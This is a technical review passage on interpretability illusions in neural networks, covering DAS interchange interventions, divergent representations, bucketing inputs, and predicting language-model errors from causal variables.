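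The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose h₁ drops to 0 on shifted inputs while h₃ still equals x. The network then outputs 0 for every x. But copying the direction from a shifted input with x = 5 into a normal run with x = 1 still gives (1, 2, 3) and an output of 5. Counterfactual simulation would therefore rate the network's wrong answer as correct.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task of picking the unrepeated name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Those in layers 7 and 8 compute whether the repeated name came first or second, and those in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a small network of 3,072 hidden units, lies between the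 two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

DAS found one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total that each component adds to and later components read from. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on later computation. These dimensions form the MLP's null space and correspond to h₃.

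The researchers scored each swap by the change in logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the right name over the repeated one. The logit difference averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing it by 100% removes the model's preference, and a larger reduction reverses it. The two sentences in each swap differed only in the order of the names.

| Part swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Swaps that changed the answer |
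|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that three main name-picking heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that can't influence the output. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, even made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks, so DAS does sometimes find a direction the model normally uses.

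Makelov and colleagues evaluated their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. New names exposed a memorising alignment map in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, but they are less useful here because the MLP direction doesn't depend on particular names. Its null-space part tracks the order of any names, and the rest of it stays nearly dormant for all of them.

One control used an MLP with random weights, scaled so its outputs were as large as the real ones. The researchers ran DAS on the random MLP and added the change from each swap to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the trained MLP had. A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so the success of the swaps seems to depend on the layer's position in the network rather than on what it computes.

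The problem persisted with more directions. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62% and changed 13% of answers. When the researchers split each direction into a null-space part and a remainder, and swapped the two parts independently, those figures fell to 17% and 2%.

They expect such directions to be common. Whenever one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one reads it, the MLPs in between also receive the feature. Their hidden activations keep the feature's two settings roughly separable, even within the null space of the output weights. Those weights can also produce any vector in the residual stream, so each MLP has some hidden direction that changes what the later component reads. An illusory direction combines this direction with one in the null space that separates the two settings. The combination is strongest when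 the two parts are equal, and in GPT-2 their lengths were about 0.65 and 0.75.

### Facts that an edit can change from the wrong layer

In the second experiment, Makelov and colleagues tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts across eight relations. One pair was the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP's activations so that swapping activations along it would make the model give the other fact's answer. The swaps often worked, but not when the researchers removed the direction's null-space part. Swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

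ROME edits a fact by changing one MLP's output weights from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$. The vector $b$ determines how strongly the edit responds to an activation, and $a$ sets the direction it adds to the output. A swap along a direction $v$ similarly measures the activation along $v$ and adds a multiple of $Wv$ to the output. Makelov and colleagues found that a one-direction intervention closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. They scored the intervention from 0 (no change in the probability of the new answer) to 1 (certainty). Every score was below 0.001 when they removed the part of $v$ in the null space of $W$.

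Makelov and colleagues also proved a converse, that any swap along one direction in an MLP has a matching edit of ROME's form with the same effect on that MLP's output at the position of the swap. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. As they say, this is fine if the aim is only to change the answer. But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer, and this affects whether finding a mechanism helps people to edit it.

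### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". In their view, Makelov and colleagues discovered ordinary facts about how networks spread information across many units.

Their main argument is that a direction the network does use will often have a null-space part too. The earlier layers determine which states the network reaches on real inputs, and those states can vary along directions that the later layers ignore. In the network with three hidden units, for example, the correct direction, (1, 0, 0), splits into (0.8, −0.4, 0), which has no effect on the output, and (0.2, 0.4, 0), which does. Swapping with (0.2, 0.4, 0) alone, from x = 5 into x = 1, gives 1.8 instead of 5. The check that exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2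 would therefore reject the only direction that everyone agrees is correct.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using the direction (0.2, 0.4, 0) at its own length of about 0.45, but the swap formula assumes a direction of length 1. Rescaling the direction to length 1 gives a new state of (1.8, 1.6, 1) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem.

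That doesn't fix the check. The output is a single number, so removing the null-space part of any direction leaves either nothing or a multiple of (1, 2, 0). With rescaling, both directions pass. Without it, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't separate the two directions here, but not for the reason they give.

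They add that the choice of units is partly arbitrary. If the illusory direction becomes one of the axes, the same network can be read as computing x − x + x, where two of the terms cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their small network but reply that in GPT-2 a similar redescription would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and researchers have good evidence that different kinds of component have different functions.

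Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments seem stronger to me than the geometric argument.

Swaps along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. The same group had seen IIAs of around 85% in other work on Alpaca, a larger model, even with new kinds of input. They therefore read 4% as a sign that DAS found nothing in the MLP. Their own replication gave about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP.

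They also distrust the logit difference. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name takes up the rest, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components usually contribute to the same task. They argue that a component matters if swapping it consistently removes half the difference, because swapping three such components together would flip the answer.

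Wu and colleagues point out that, in the factual recall experiments, the researchers learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to support the rule "return the source's answer", which fits any model that gives answers. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others.

Neither experiment found a direction in a language model that passes most swaps on new inputs through a dormant pathway. The name task used new inputs, but the swaps rarely changed the answer. The swaps did change the answer on factual recall, though they were not tested on new inputs. A team that required high IIA across many unseen examples would have rejected both kinds of direction.

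The disagreement about what counts as an explanation is harder to settle. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation. They can't rule out that the MLP contains two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel, though they doubt that nearly every MLP on such a path would contain such a pair. Their stricter standard is the useful one for predicting errors, because a forecast of which ordinary answers will be wrong has to concern the parts of the network that produce those answers.

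### States that the network never reaches

In ordinary runs, the small network's states all have the form (x, 0, x), so the state (1, 2, 3) never occurs. Grant, Han and colleagues call such states divergent and show that swaps almost inevitably produce them (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, 2025).

If the natural states of a network's two hidden units fill a disc of radius 1, swapping coordinates between two of those states can produce one outside the disc. For example, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps stay within the natural states only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values also occurs naturally. For a convex set of states, this means the set must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. DAS rotates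 the states before swapping coordinates, so the box would have to line up with the learned axes. Whenever a variable and its background vary together, some swaps will produce combinations that do not occur naturally.

They also measured divergence in language models for three common methods, including a version of DAS. For each method, the altered states differed from natural states more than two comparable sets of natural states differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

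Even the correct swap in the small network causes divergence. Copying h₁ from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1 gives the hidden state (5, 0, 1), but this divergence is harmless because the output ignores h₃. Grant and colleagues generalise this with the behavioural null space, the set of changes that leave a computation's output the same for every state under consideration. These changes are harmless to many claims about the computation as a whole.

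Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. The illusory swap's (1, 2, 3) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) by (−4, 2, −2), which also has no effect on the output, because −4 + 2 × 2 = 0. This difference is consistent with the claim that the final step adds h₁ to twice h₂, but it refutes the claim that the swapped direction carries x in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues warn that a change can be harmless to a whole computation and still mislead about its parts.

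Harmful divergence often works through a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but becomes active under the intervention. In one example, three units each output 0 unless their input is positive, and the network assigns an input to class A if the sum of their outputs is above 0. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B.

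A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network assigns to A. The whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which outputs 0 on all four natural states, so the intervention succeeds without showing how the network normally detects A. With the other B state, the same addition works through a unit that class A uses, so an intervention that is informative on one input can be misleading on another.

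The side effects may also appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal and a class C. With the third unit at 0.5, the answer changes to C once the signal passes 0.75, while no natural state gives C until the signal passes 1.25. Tests with a signal below 0.75 would miss this effect. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context, which is impossible in practice.

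### Keeping swaps close to natural states

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to penalise divergence while DAS is learning. If a swap should leave the network with certain values of its variables, they collect natural states that have those values and average them. The training error then becomes

$$\ell = \ell_Q + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})\right).$$

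Here $\ell_Q$ is the usual DAS error, $\hat h$ is the state after the swap, $h_{CL}$ is the average natural state, and $\varepsilon$ is the penalty's weight. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

To test shifted inputs, they generated artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes. For this experiment they replaced the usual error with the penalty, applied only to the subspaces of the learned variables. Divergence along the meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed above 99% on classes left out of training.

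They then divided the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, learned an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. Alignments trained with the penalty did better. Across 30 results, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the test group, and higher divergence went with lower IIA. This is encouraging evidence that divergence predicts where an alignment will stop working, but IIA measures the success of swaps, so the result doesn't show whether divergence predicts where the network will give wrong answers.

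The table compares three directions for swaps from x = 5 into x = 1 in the three-unit network. All three score 100% on normal inputs.

| Direction | State after the swap | Distance from the natural state (5, 0, 5) | Output on normal inputs | Output if h₃ is 0 on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 4.0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | 4.9 | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 3 |

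The penalty in the equation favours (1, 0, 1), which causes no divergence and leaves h₂ unchanged. But this direction also includes h₃, so it still gives a false alarm when h₃ drops to 0. Only (1, 0, 0) still works after the shift, even though it causes more divergence on normal inputs. Keeping swaps natural removes the hidden pathway here, but it doesn't distinguish the unit the network uses from one that varies with it.

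Averages of natural states can also be poor targets. In the example with classes A and B, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network gives a score of 0 and so does not classify as A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

### Checks that expose the illusion

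The simplest check is to swap the whole component that contains the learned direction. In the three-unit network, copying both h₂ and h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output stays at 1. This shows that the direction (0, 1, 1) works through a pathway the network does not normally use, which removing the direction's null-space part does not reveal. In GPT-2, the same check gave different results for the MLP and the residual stream. The check can't distinguish an unused component from one whose parts cancel, but in both cases the component as a whole isn't responsible for the network's ordinary answer.

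Removing the learned direction is a poor check on the result of swapping it. Removing the (0, 1, 1) component from the state (1, 0, 1) leaves (1, −0.5, 0.5), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The removal disturbs the dormant unit just as the swap did, so the two results are not independent evidence.

It helps to record how the direction behaves without intervention. Makelov and colleagues found that the null-space part of their MLP direction clearly separated the two name orders, while the part that could affect the output hardly did. For the residual stream direction, they found that only the expected heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote to it differently for the two orders. This direction was also close to the one the later heads were most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). They recommend running DAS on the residual stream because earlier components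 can't bypass it. This evidence should supplement swaps, not replace them, because, as Wu and colleagues note, activations can correlate strongly with a concept but have little effect on the output.

Software can flag divergent states automatically. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during a language model's training, measures how far each altered state lies from natural ones. It labels a distant state harmless if the intervention had a small effect and harmful if it had a large one. By that rule, the correct swap of h₁ would count as harmful, because (5, 0, 1) is unnatural and the output changes from 1 to 5. Nadaf calls the tool "a partial mitigation, not a solution".

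For predicting failures, the most relevant check is to include inputs on which features that usually vary together do not. In the three-unit network, a few pairs with h₃ at 0 would rule out both (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Nobody has a list of such features for a language model, so researchers have to guess which ones the shift will separate. They should also compare each failed swap with the network's ordinary answer. If swaps fail on inputs that the network answers correctly, the failure points to a problem with the alignment or a different mechanism on those inputs.

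## Explanations that hold on only part of the input range

When an explanation holds for only some inputs, its IIA is intermediate, and the score doesn't identify those inputs. Two older studies, neither of which used interchange interventions, show how strongly an explanation can depend on the data it is based on.

### A neuron with several meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT with 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top Quora sentences were questions about what a song meant. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets described events on a given date, such as an air battle in 1940. Those from the novels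 described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons, against 14% of the random sets. But they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space, which are not expected to have a meaning. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

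Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each source occupies its own region, and sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar things. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction therefore share a theme that changes with the source. A few directions kept their meaning across sources. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four sources.

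This study covers descriptions based on observation, which nobody had checked by intervening on the network, so it doesn't show that verified explanations are equally fragile.

### Simplified copies that stop matching

Researchers often study a simplified copy of part of a network because it is easier to understand, and assume that the original works the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by comparing the copy's predictions with the original's on new kinds of input.

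In one experiment, small two-layer transformers were trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They had to predict the right closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten places earlier. They did this perfectly for arrangements of opening and closing brackets seen in training, almost perfectly for new arrangements, and about 75% of the time for strings with deeper nesting than in training.

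The simplifications applied to the second layer's attention, which selects the earlier brackets the network uses. One kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that control this selection, chosen to preserve the most variation across 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified copy matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it differed considerably from the original, which was still almost always right, so someone who trusted the copy would have predicted failures that didn't happen.

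Another simplification directed all attention to the highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original model except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a forecast based on it would have missed some of the original model's errors.

The gap also appeared in larger networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplified copies agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, even when Friedman and colleagues counted only characters that the original predicted correctly. The worst case was an attention head that seems to copy earlier words. When it was simplified, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unseen languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, contrary to what the bracket experiment would suggest.

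Including shifted inputs when fitting the copy might narrow some of these gaps, as Friedman and colleagues suggest. But this kind of simplification tends to drop features that account for little of the overall variation, even if they matter a great deal on unusual inputs.

### Sorting inputs by whether swaps succeed

Swaps show more directly where an explanation holds. Geiger and colleagues (2021) built a graph of 1,000 examples, connecting two examples if swaps between them succeeded in both directions. They then looked for the largest set in which every example was connected to every other. The high-level model was an exact match on that set. However, one stray failure is enough to exclude an example.

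Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned the idea into a more forgiving procedure:

1. Choose a task that the network does reliably and keep only the inputs it answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment for a high-level variable, for example with DAS.
3. Run swaps between all pairs of inputs and link two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. Then search for large groups, which they call buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs have a link. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds one input at a time.
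4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, from either hand-labelled properties of the input or features of the network's activations.

The last step makes the result useful for prediction, because it can place an input without running any swaps on it.

### A logic task where the groups can be worked out

Their first test used GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to label a sequence of six tokens "true" if P or Q holds. P holds when the third token differs from the fifth and the first differs from the sixth. Q holds when the second token equals the fourth. P is true a quarter of the time and Q half the time. The network was right on 99.7% of test sequences.

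Li and colleagues deliberately began with a poor high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a location in layer 7 where this variable had an IIA of about 0.78, and a later search found that this location carries Q. If it carries nothing else, we can predict the effect of each swap.

| P in the base | P in the source | Share of pairs | Network's output | High-level model's output |
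|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | Q of the source | Q of the source |
| true | true | 1/16 | true | true |
| true | false | 3/16 | true | Q of the source |
| false | true | 3/16 | Q of the source | true |

The two models always agree in the first two rows. In the other two, they agree only when the source's Q is true, which is half the time. The expected IIA is therefore 13/16, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The bucketing procedure separated the inputs by whether P was true, without access to this table.

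Both buckets have a high IIA, but the one where P is true for both inputs is much less informative. The answer there is "true" whatever Q is, so swaps would succeed even if the chosen place carried nothing. When P is false for both inputs, the answer depends on Q, so a successful swap shows that the chosen place carries Q.

Li and colleagues also used the split to improve the explanation. They added P as a variable of its own, found where the network computes it, and repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker signal for P, which separated the inputs by the first of P's two comparisons. Starting from only the output variable, they arrived at the hierarchy that matches the formula "P or Q", although the network could have reached the same answers through a different but equivalent formula. The task has only a handful of true-or-false variables, and they expect large buckets to be harder to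 find when many variables interact.

### Buckets that pass too easily

The same problem affects the experiment on facts about cities. Llama-3.1-8B completes prompts such as "People in Paris speak", and the aim is to find a subspace that carries a city's language separately from its country, continent, time zone and coordinates. The experiment uses a version of DAS with two training goals. Copying the subspace should change the language the model gives and leave the other attributes unchanged.

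On held-out cities the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had a link. Bucketing then separated out a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The other cities remained in a diffuse group where most swaps failed. A classifier assigned new cities to these groups with 90% accuracy.

Li and colleagues describe the subspace as highly faithful within the two languages, which seems too generous. If London and Sydney swap languages, the model should still answer "English" for both, so a subspace with no influence on language would pass every such test. The informative swaps are between cities with different languages, and these mostly failed. Counting only these swaps would have avoided the confusion. The bucketing was useful in showing that the learned subspace separates a few languages without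 encoding language in general, but it did not find a region where the explanation holds.

### Finding a name in a list

The strongest of the three experiments uses a task from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025). A model reads a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answers a question such as "Who loves pie?" Studies of lists with two or three entries had found that models do this by position. In this example, the model uses "pie" to locate the second entry and then retrieves the name there.

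Li and colleagues tested this explanation on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with lists of ten people, each filling a container with a liquid. The model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly. They then took 512 correctly answered prompts and swapped the whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15 between them. Of the prompt pairs, 24% had a link. The IIA must be between 24% and 62%, because a pair without a link can still have one successful swap out of two.

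The large bucket consisted mainly of questions about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, the first three entries and the last. Selecting a group because its swaps succeed guarantees a high IIA, but chance is unlikely to explain a group this large. If 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were linked at random, the probability of finding even nine prompts that were all linked to each other would be less than one in a thousand. The swaps are also more demanding than in the language task. If the questions are spread evenly over the four positions, three quarters of the pairs in the bucket ask about different positions, so the swap has to change the answer.

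The bucket also generalized to new prompts. A classifier that used only the position of the queried entry selected prompts with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of the pairs among them had a link. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The prompts it selected had an IIA of 98%, and 97% of the pairs had a link. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain information about the boundary that the position alone does not. That is plausible, but a classifier can also raise its IIA by selecting fewer prompts.

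These new prompts came from the same distribution as the old ones. A classifier has to put every input into one of the buckets it knows, even when none is right. The rule "0, 1, 2 and 9", for example, would fail on longer lists. Position 9 is the last entry in a list of ten but is in the middle of a list of twenty, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism is weak. The rule would wrongly put questions about position 9 in the reliable bucket and leave out the actual last entry. "The first three and the last" would probably extend better, but the ten-entry data fit both rules equally well.

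### What takes over in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 entries and designed pairs of inputs for which different mechanisms predict different answers. In one example, the base list is Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source list is Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the model's state at the last token from the source into the base. The answer then depends on what that state carries:

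- If it carries a position, which is the second entry, the model should answer "jam".
- If it carries the word from the question, Ann, the model should look her up in the base list and answer "ale". They call this the lexical mechanism.
- If it carries a pointer to the source's answer, the model should find that word in the base list and answer "pie". They call this the reflexive mechanism.

The positional mechanism dominated for the first and last entries. In the middle of a 20-entry list, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. In many of the other cases, the model chose an entry close to the right position. The model also relied more on the other two mechanisms there, and which of them contributed more depended on the answer's position in the entry. A model reads from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. To answer "Who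 loves tea?", the model relies mainly on a pointer to "Tim" that it stored when it reached "tea".

To distinguish a pointer to the answer from the answer itself, the researchers replaced the source's answer with "cod", which was not in the base list. Copying the state at the same layer didn't make the model output "cod", as one would expect if the state held a pointer with nothing to point to. Copying it one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

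The overall pattern was the same in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on the tasks tested. The positional mechanism got weaker in the middle of the list as the number of entries grew. Adding filler sentences to give all lists the same text length hardly changed this, so the number of entries seems to be the main cause.

These findings led to an explanation that covers the whole list. It gives each entry $i$ a score for how likely the model is to choose it:

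$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ is largest for positions in the middle, which accounts for the near misses. The other two terms each add to the score of a single entry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations of the three positions and tested the result on held-out combinations. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the predictions scored 0.95 on average. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all 20 entries as equally likely (0.50).

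### Using different explanations for different inputs

The formula builds on *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025), which assigns different high-level models to different sets of inputs. Any remaining inputs go to a trivial model that represents only the final output. This model is always accurate, so an explanation can reach 100% IIA by assigning every input to it. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both IIA and strength, the share of inputs that a non-trivial model covers.

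One of the networks studied is GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The early layers keep the numbers separate and the last layer holds only the total. The layers between are harder to describe because no partial sum fits all inputs. In layer 7, combining two high-level models covered more inputs at a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than either model could alone. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single models covered at most about half the inputs at 100% IIA, while two different combinations covered 75% and 88%. At 80% IIA, a single model could cover every input, so combining models no longer had an advantage.

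Some of this gain is automatic, because the researchers used the same swaps to match inputs to models and to score the result, and adding more models to choose from cannot lower the score. The method also produces only a list of matched inputs, with no rule for new ones. The formula for name retrieval is more useful for prediction because it specifies in advance how the mixture should change with position.

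### Where the explanation fails and where the answers fail

Before sorting the inputs, Li and colleagues discard those the network gets wrong, so that they don't attribute the network's mistakes to the explanation. Their procedure therefore shows where an explanation fails, which need not be where the network's behaviour fails.

The discarded inputs may be the ones that matter most to someone checking a fix. Suppose a team audits the earlier invented network, whose hazard detector responds only to English, with hazardous and harmless requests in English and French. The first step removes every hazardous French request, because the network wrongly answers them all. Every swap among the remaining requests succeeds, including those that copy a refusal into a harmless French request. The team would find one perfect bucket and no sign of a problem with French.

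It would do better with the other two invented faults, where the network ignores the variable in French text or the French text overrides it. In both cases, copying a refusal into a harmless French request would fail, so these requests would not be linked to hazardous English ones. The team would learn that something is wrong with how the network handles French, even though every answer in the audit was correct.

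In the list task, the positional explanation's failures clearly don't coincide with the model's errors. The explanation mostly fails for the six positions from 3 to 8, but the model answers less than 2% of all questions incorrectly. Even if all of these errors were in those six positions, and the questions were spread evenly across positions, the model would still get more than 96% of the questions there right. It stays accurate because the three mechanisms normally point to the same entry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to construct inputs that made them point to different entries, and when they made two of the mechanisms point to the same entry, the model consistently gave the right answer.

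In the bracket networks, the low-dimensional copy failed on new arrangements where the network did not, while the other copy avoided errors that the network made on deeper nesting. The low-dimensional copy also matched the network less well on deeper nesting. It reproduced the network's mistakes mainly at familiar depths, and its mistakes no longer resembled the network's beyond ten levels, where a forecast would have been most useful.

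Longer lists might bring the two closer together, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give only one accuracy for an undisturbed model, 98%, and they don't state the list length for that experiment or break the figure down by position. When they removed the words that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms needed, the model fell back on the positional one and often chose a neighbouring entry. Filler text had a similar but milder effect. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list apart from the first entry. They suggest that this could explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts. It also implies that long filler should cause errors mainly in the first half of the list after the first entry, which could be checked by counting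 wrong answers at each position.

Inputs that the network gets wrong should fall mostly outside a bucket, although many that it gets right will too. Suppose the network gets one input wrong, and a bucket contains a second input with the same correct value of the variable, stored in the same way as in the rest of the bucket. If the first input stores that value correctly, copying it in from the second changes nothing, so the answer stays wrong and the swap fails. If the first input stores the value incorrectly, copying it into the second should produce a wrong answer there, so in both cases the two inputs have no link.

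Requiring swaps to succeed both ways matters here. In the earlier three-unit network, swapping the misleading direction from a shifted input with x = 5 into a normal run succeeded even though the network got the shifted input wrong. The reverse swap, from a normal run with x = 1 into the run on the shifted input, gives −4 instead of 1, so the two inputs would not be linked.

It is reasonable to test a new input further if it lies outside the bucket. An input inside should be somewhat safer, at least if someone has run the swaps and not just the classifier. Nobody has measured how much safer in these experiments, which would require keeping the wrong answers and comparing error rates inside and outside the bucket. The list task is poorly suited to this comparison because its error rate is below 2%, which leaves at most 20 wrong answers among the 1,024 prompts that Li and colleagues generated.

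## Predicting which answers will be wrong from verified causal variables

The list task produced too few errors to show whether wrong answers fall outside the region where an explanation holds. Huang and colleagues chose tasks and rewordings that produced more errors. They gave every answer a score based on a verified causal variable and measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar and on shifted inputs.

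The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, and covered five tasks with two shifts each. The tasks were the Harry Potter instruction, checking a price against two limits, picking the unrepeated name, naming the country a city is in (using a dataset called RAVEL), and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

Some of the shifts look trivial. A poster by Huang and colleagues shows an algebra question whose answer is 4. The model chose correctly when the options were labeled A to D, but when they were labeled Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, it chose Delta, which was 6.

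### Copying a variable into verified inputs

Counterfactual simulation assumes that a model which answers correctly by a systematic method will compute the same variable on a new input, in a form that also works elsewhere. For the city task, it goes as follows:

1. Using inputs that the model answered correctly (the verified inputs), the researchers find where it stores the country. DAS located this variable at the last token of the city's name, around layers 13 and 14.
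2. They run the model on the new input, note its answer, and record the activations that hold the variable.
3. They write those activations into the model's runs on K verified inputs and let it finish each answer.
4. The score is the share of those runs that give the same answer as the model gave on the new input.

In symbols, with $v_x$ for the variable's activations on the new input $x$ and $b_i$ for a verified input,

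$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}(b_i \leftarrow v_x) = \text{answer}(x)\right].$$

Suppose the model says that Turin is in Italy. If copying the variable into ten verified inputs gives "Italy" every time, the score is 1. Suppose instead that the model says Turin is in Suriname, because every other city in the prompt was. The activations at "Turin" may still hold the right country. If they do, all ten runs give "Italy" rather than "Suriname", and the score is 0.

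The average over verified inputs estimates how likely the variable alone is to produce the model's answer, regardless of the background. A low average means that the answer depended on something else.

Another version uses the average log-probability of the first few tokens of the answer as the score, so it needs no rules for extracting the answer from the text. This version can perform much worse. When the currency changed in the price task, its AUC-ROC was 0.62, compared with 0.86 for the version that compares answers. The model explains its reasoning at length in this task, so two runs can probably reach the same conclusion in different words.

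If the high-level causal model has several variables, the researchers test each one separately and treat the others as background. The price task has two, which record whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The neural network seems to answer "no" as soon as the first check fails, so copying the second variable is informative only if the verified price passes the first check.

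### Value probing and the simpler methods

Value probing uses the variable without copying it. It trains a linear classifier on verified inputs to predict the variable's value, such as the country, from its activations. A new input's score is the probability of the classifier's most likely value, so activations halfway between "Italy" and "France" get a low score.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that activations outside the verified range could get low scores. A linear classifier often gives them high scores instead. Suppose a variable has two values, with activations near −1 and 1 on verified inputs, and the classifier gives the second value a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2a})$ at activation $a$. The score is 0.88 at $a = 1$ and almost 1 at $a = 10$, even though no verified input had an activation near 10. This may be one reason value probing did poorly on some shifted inputs.

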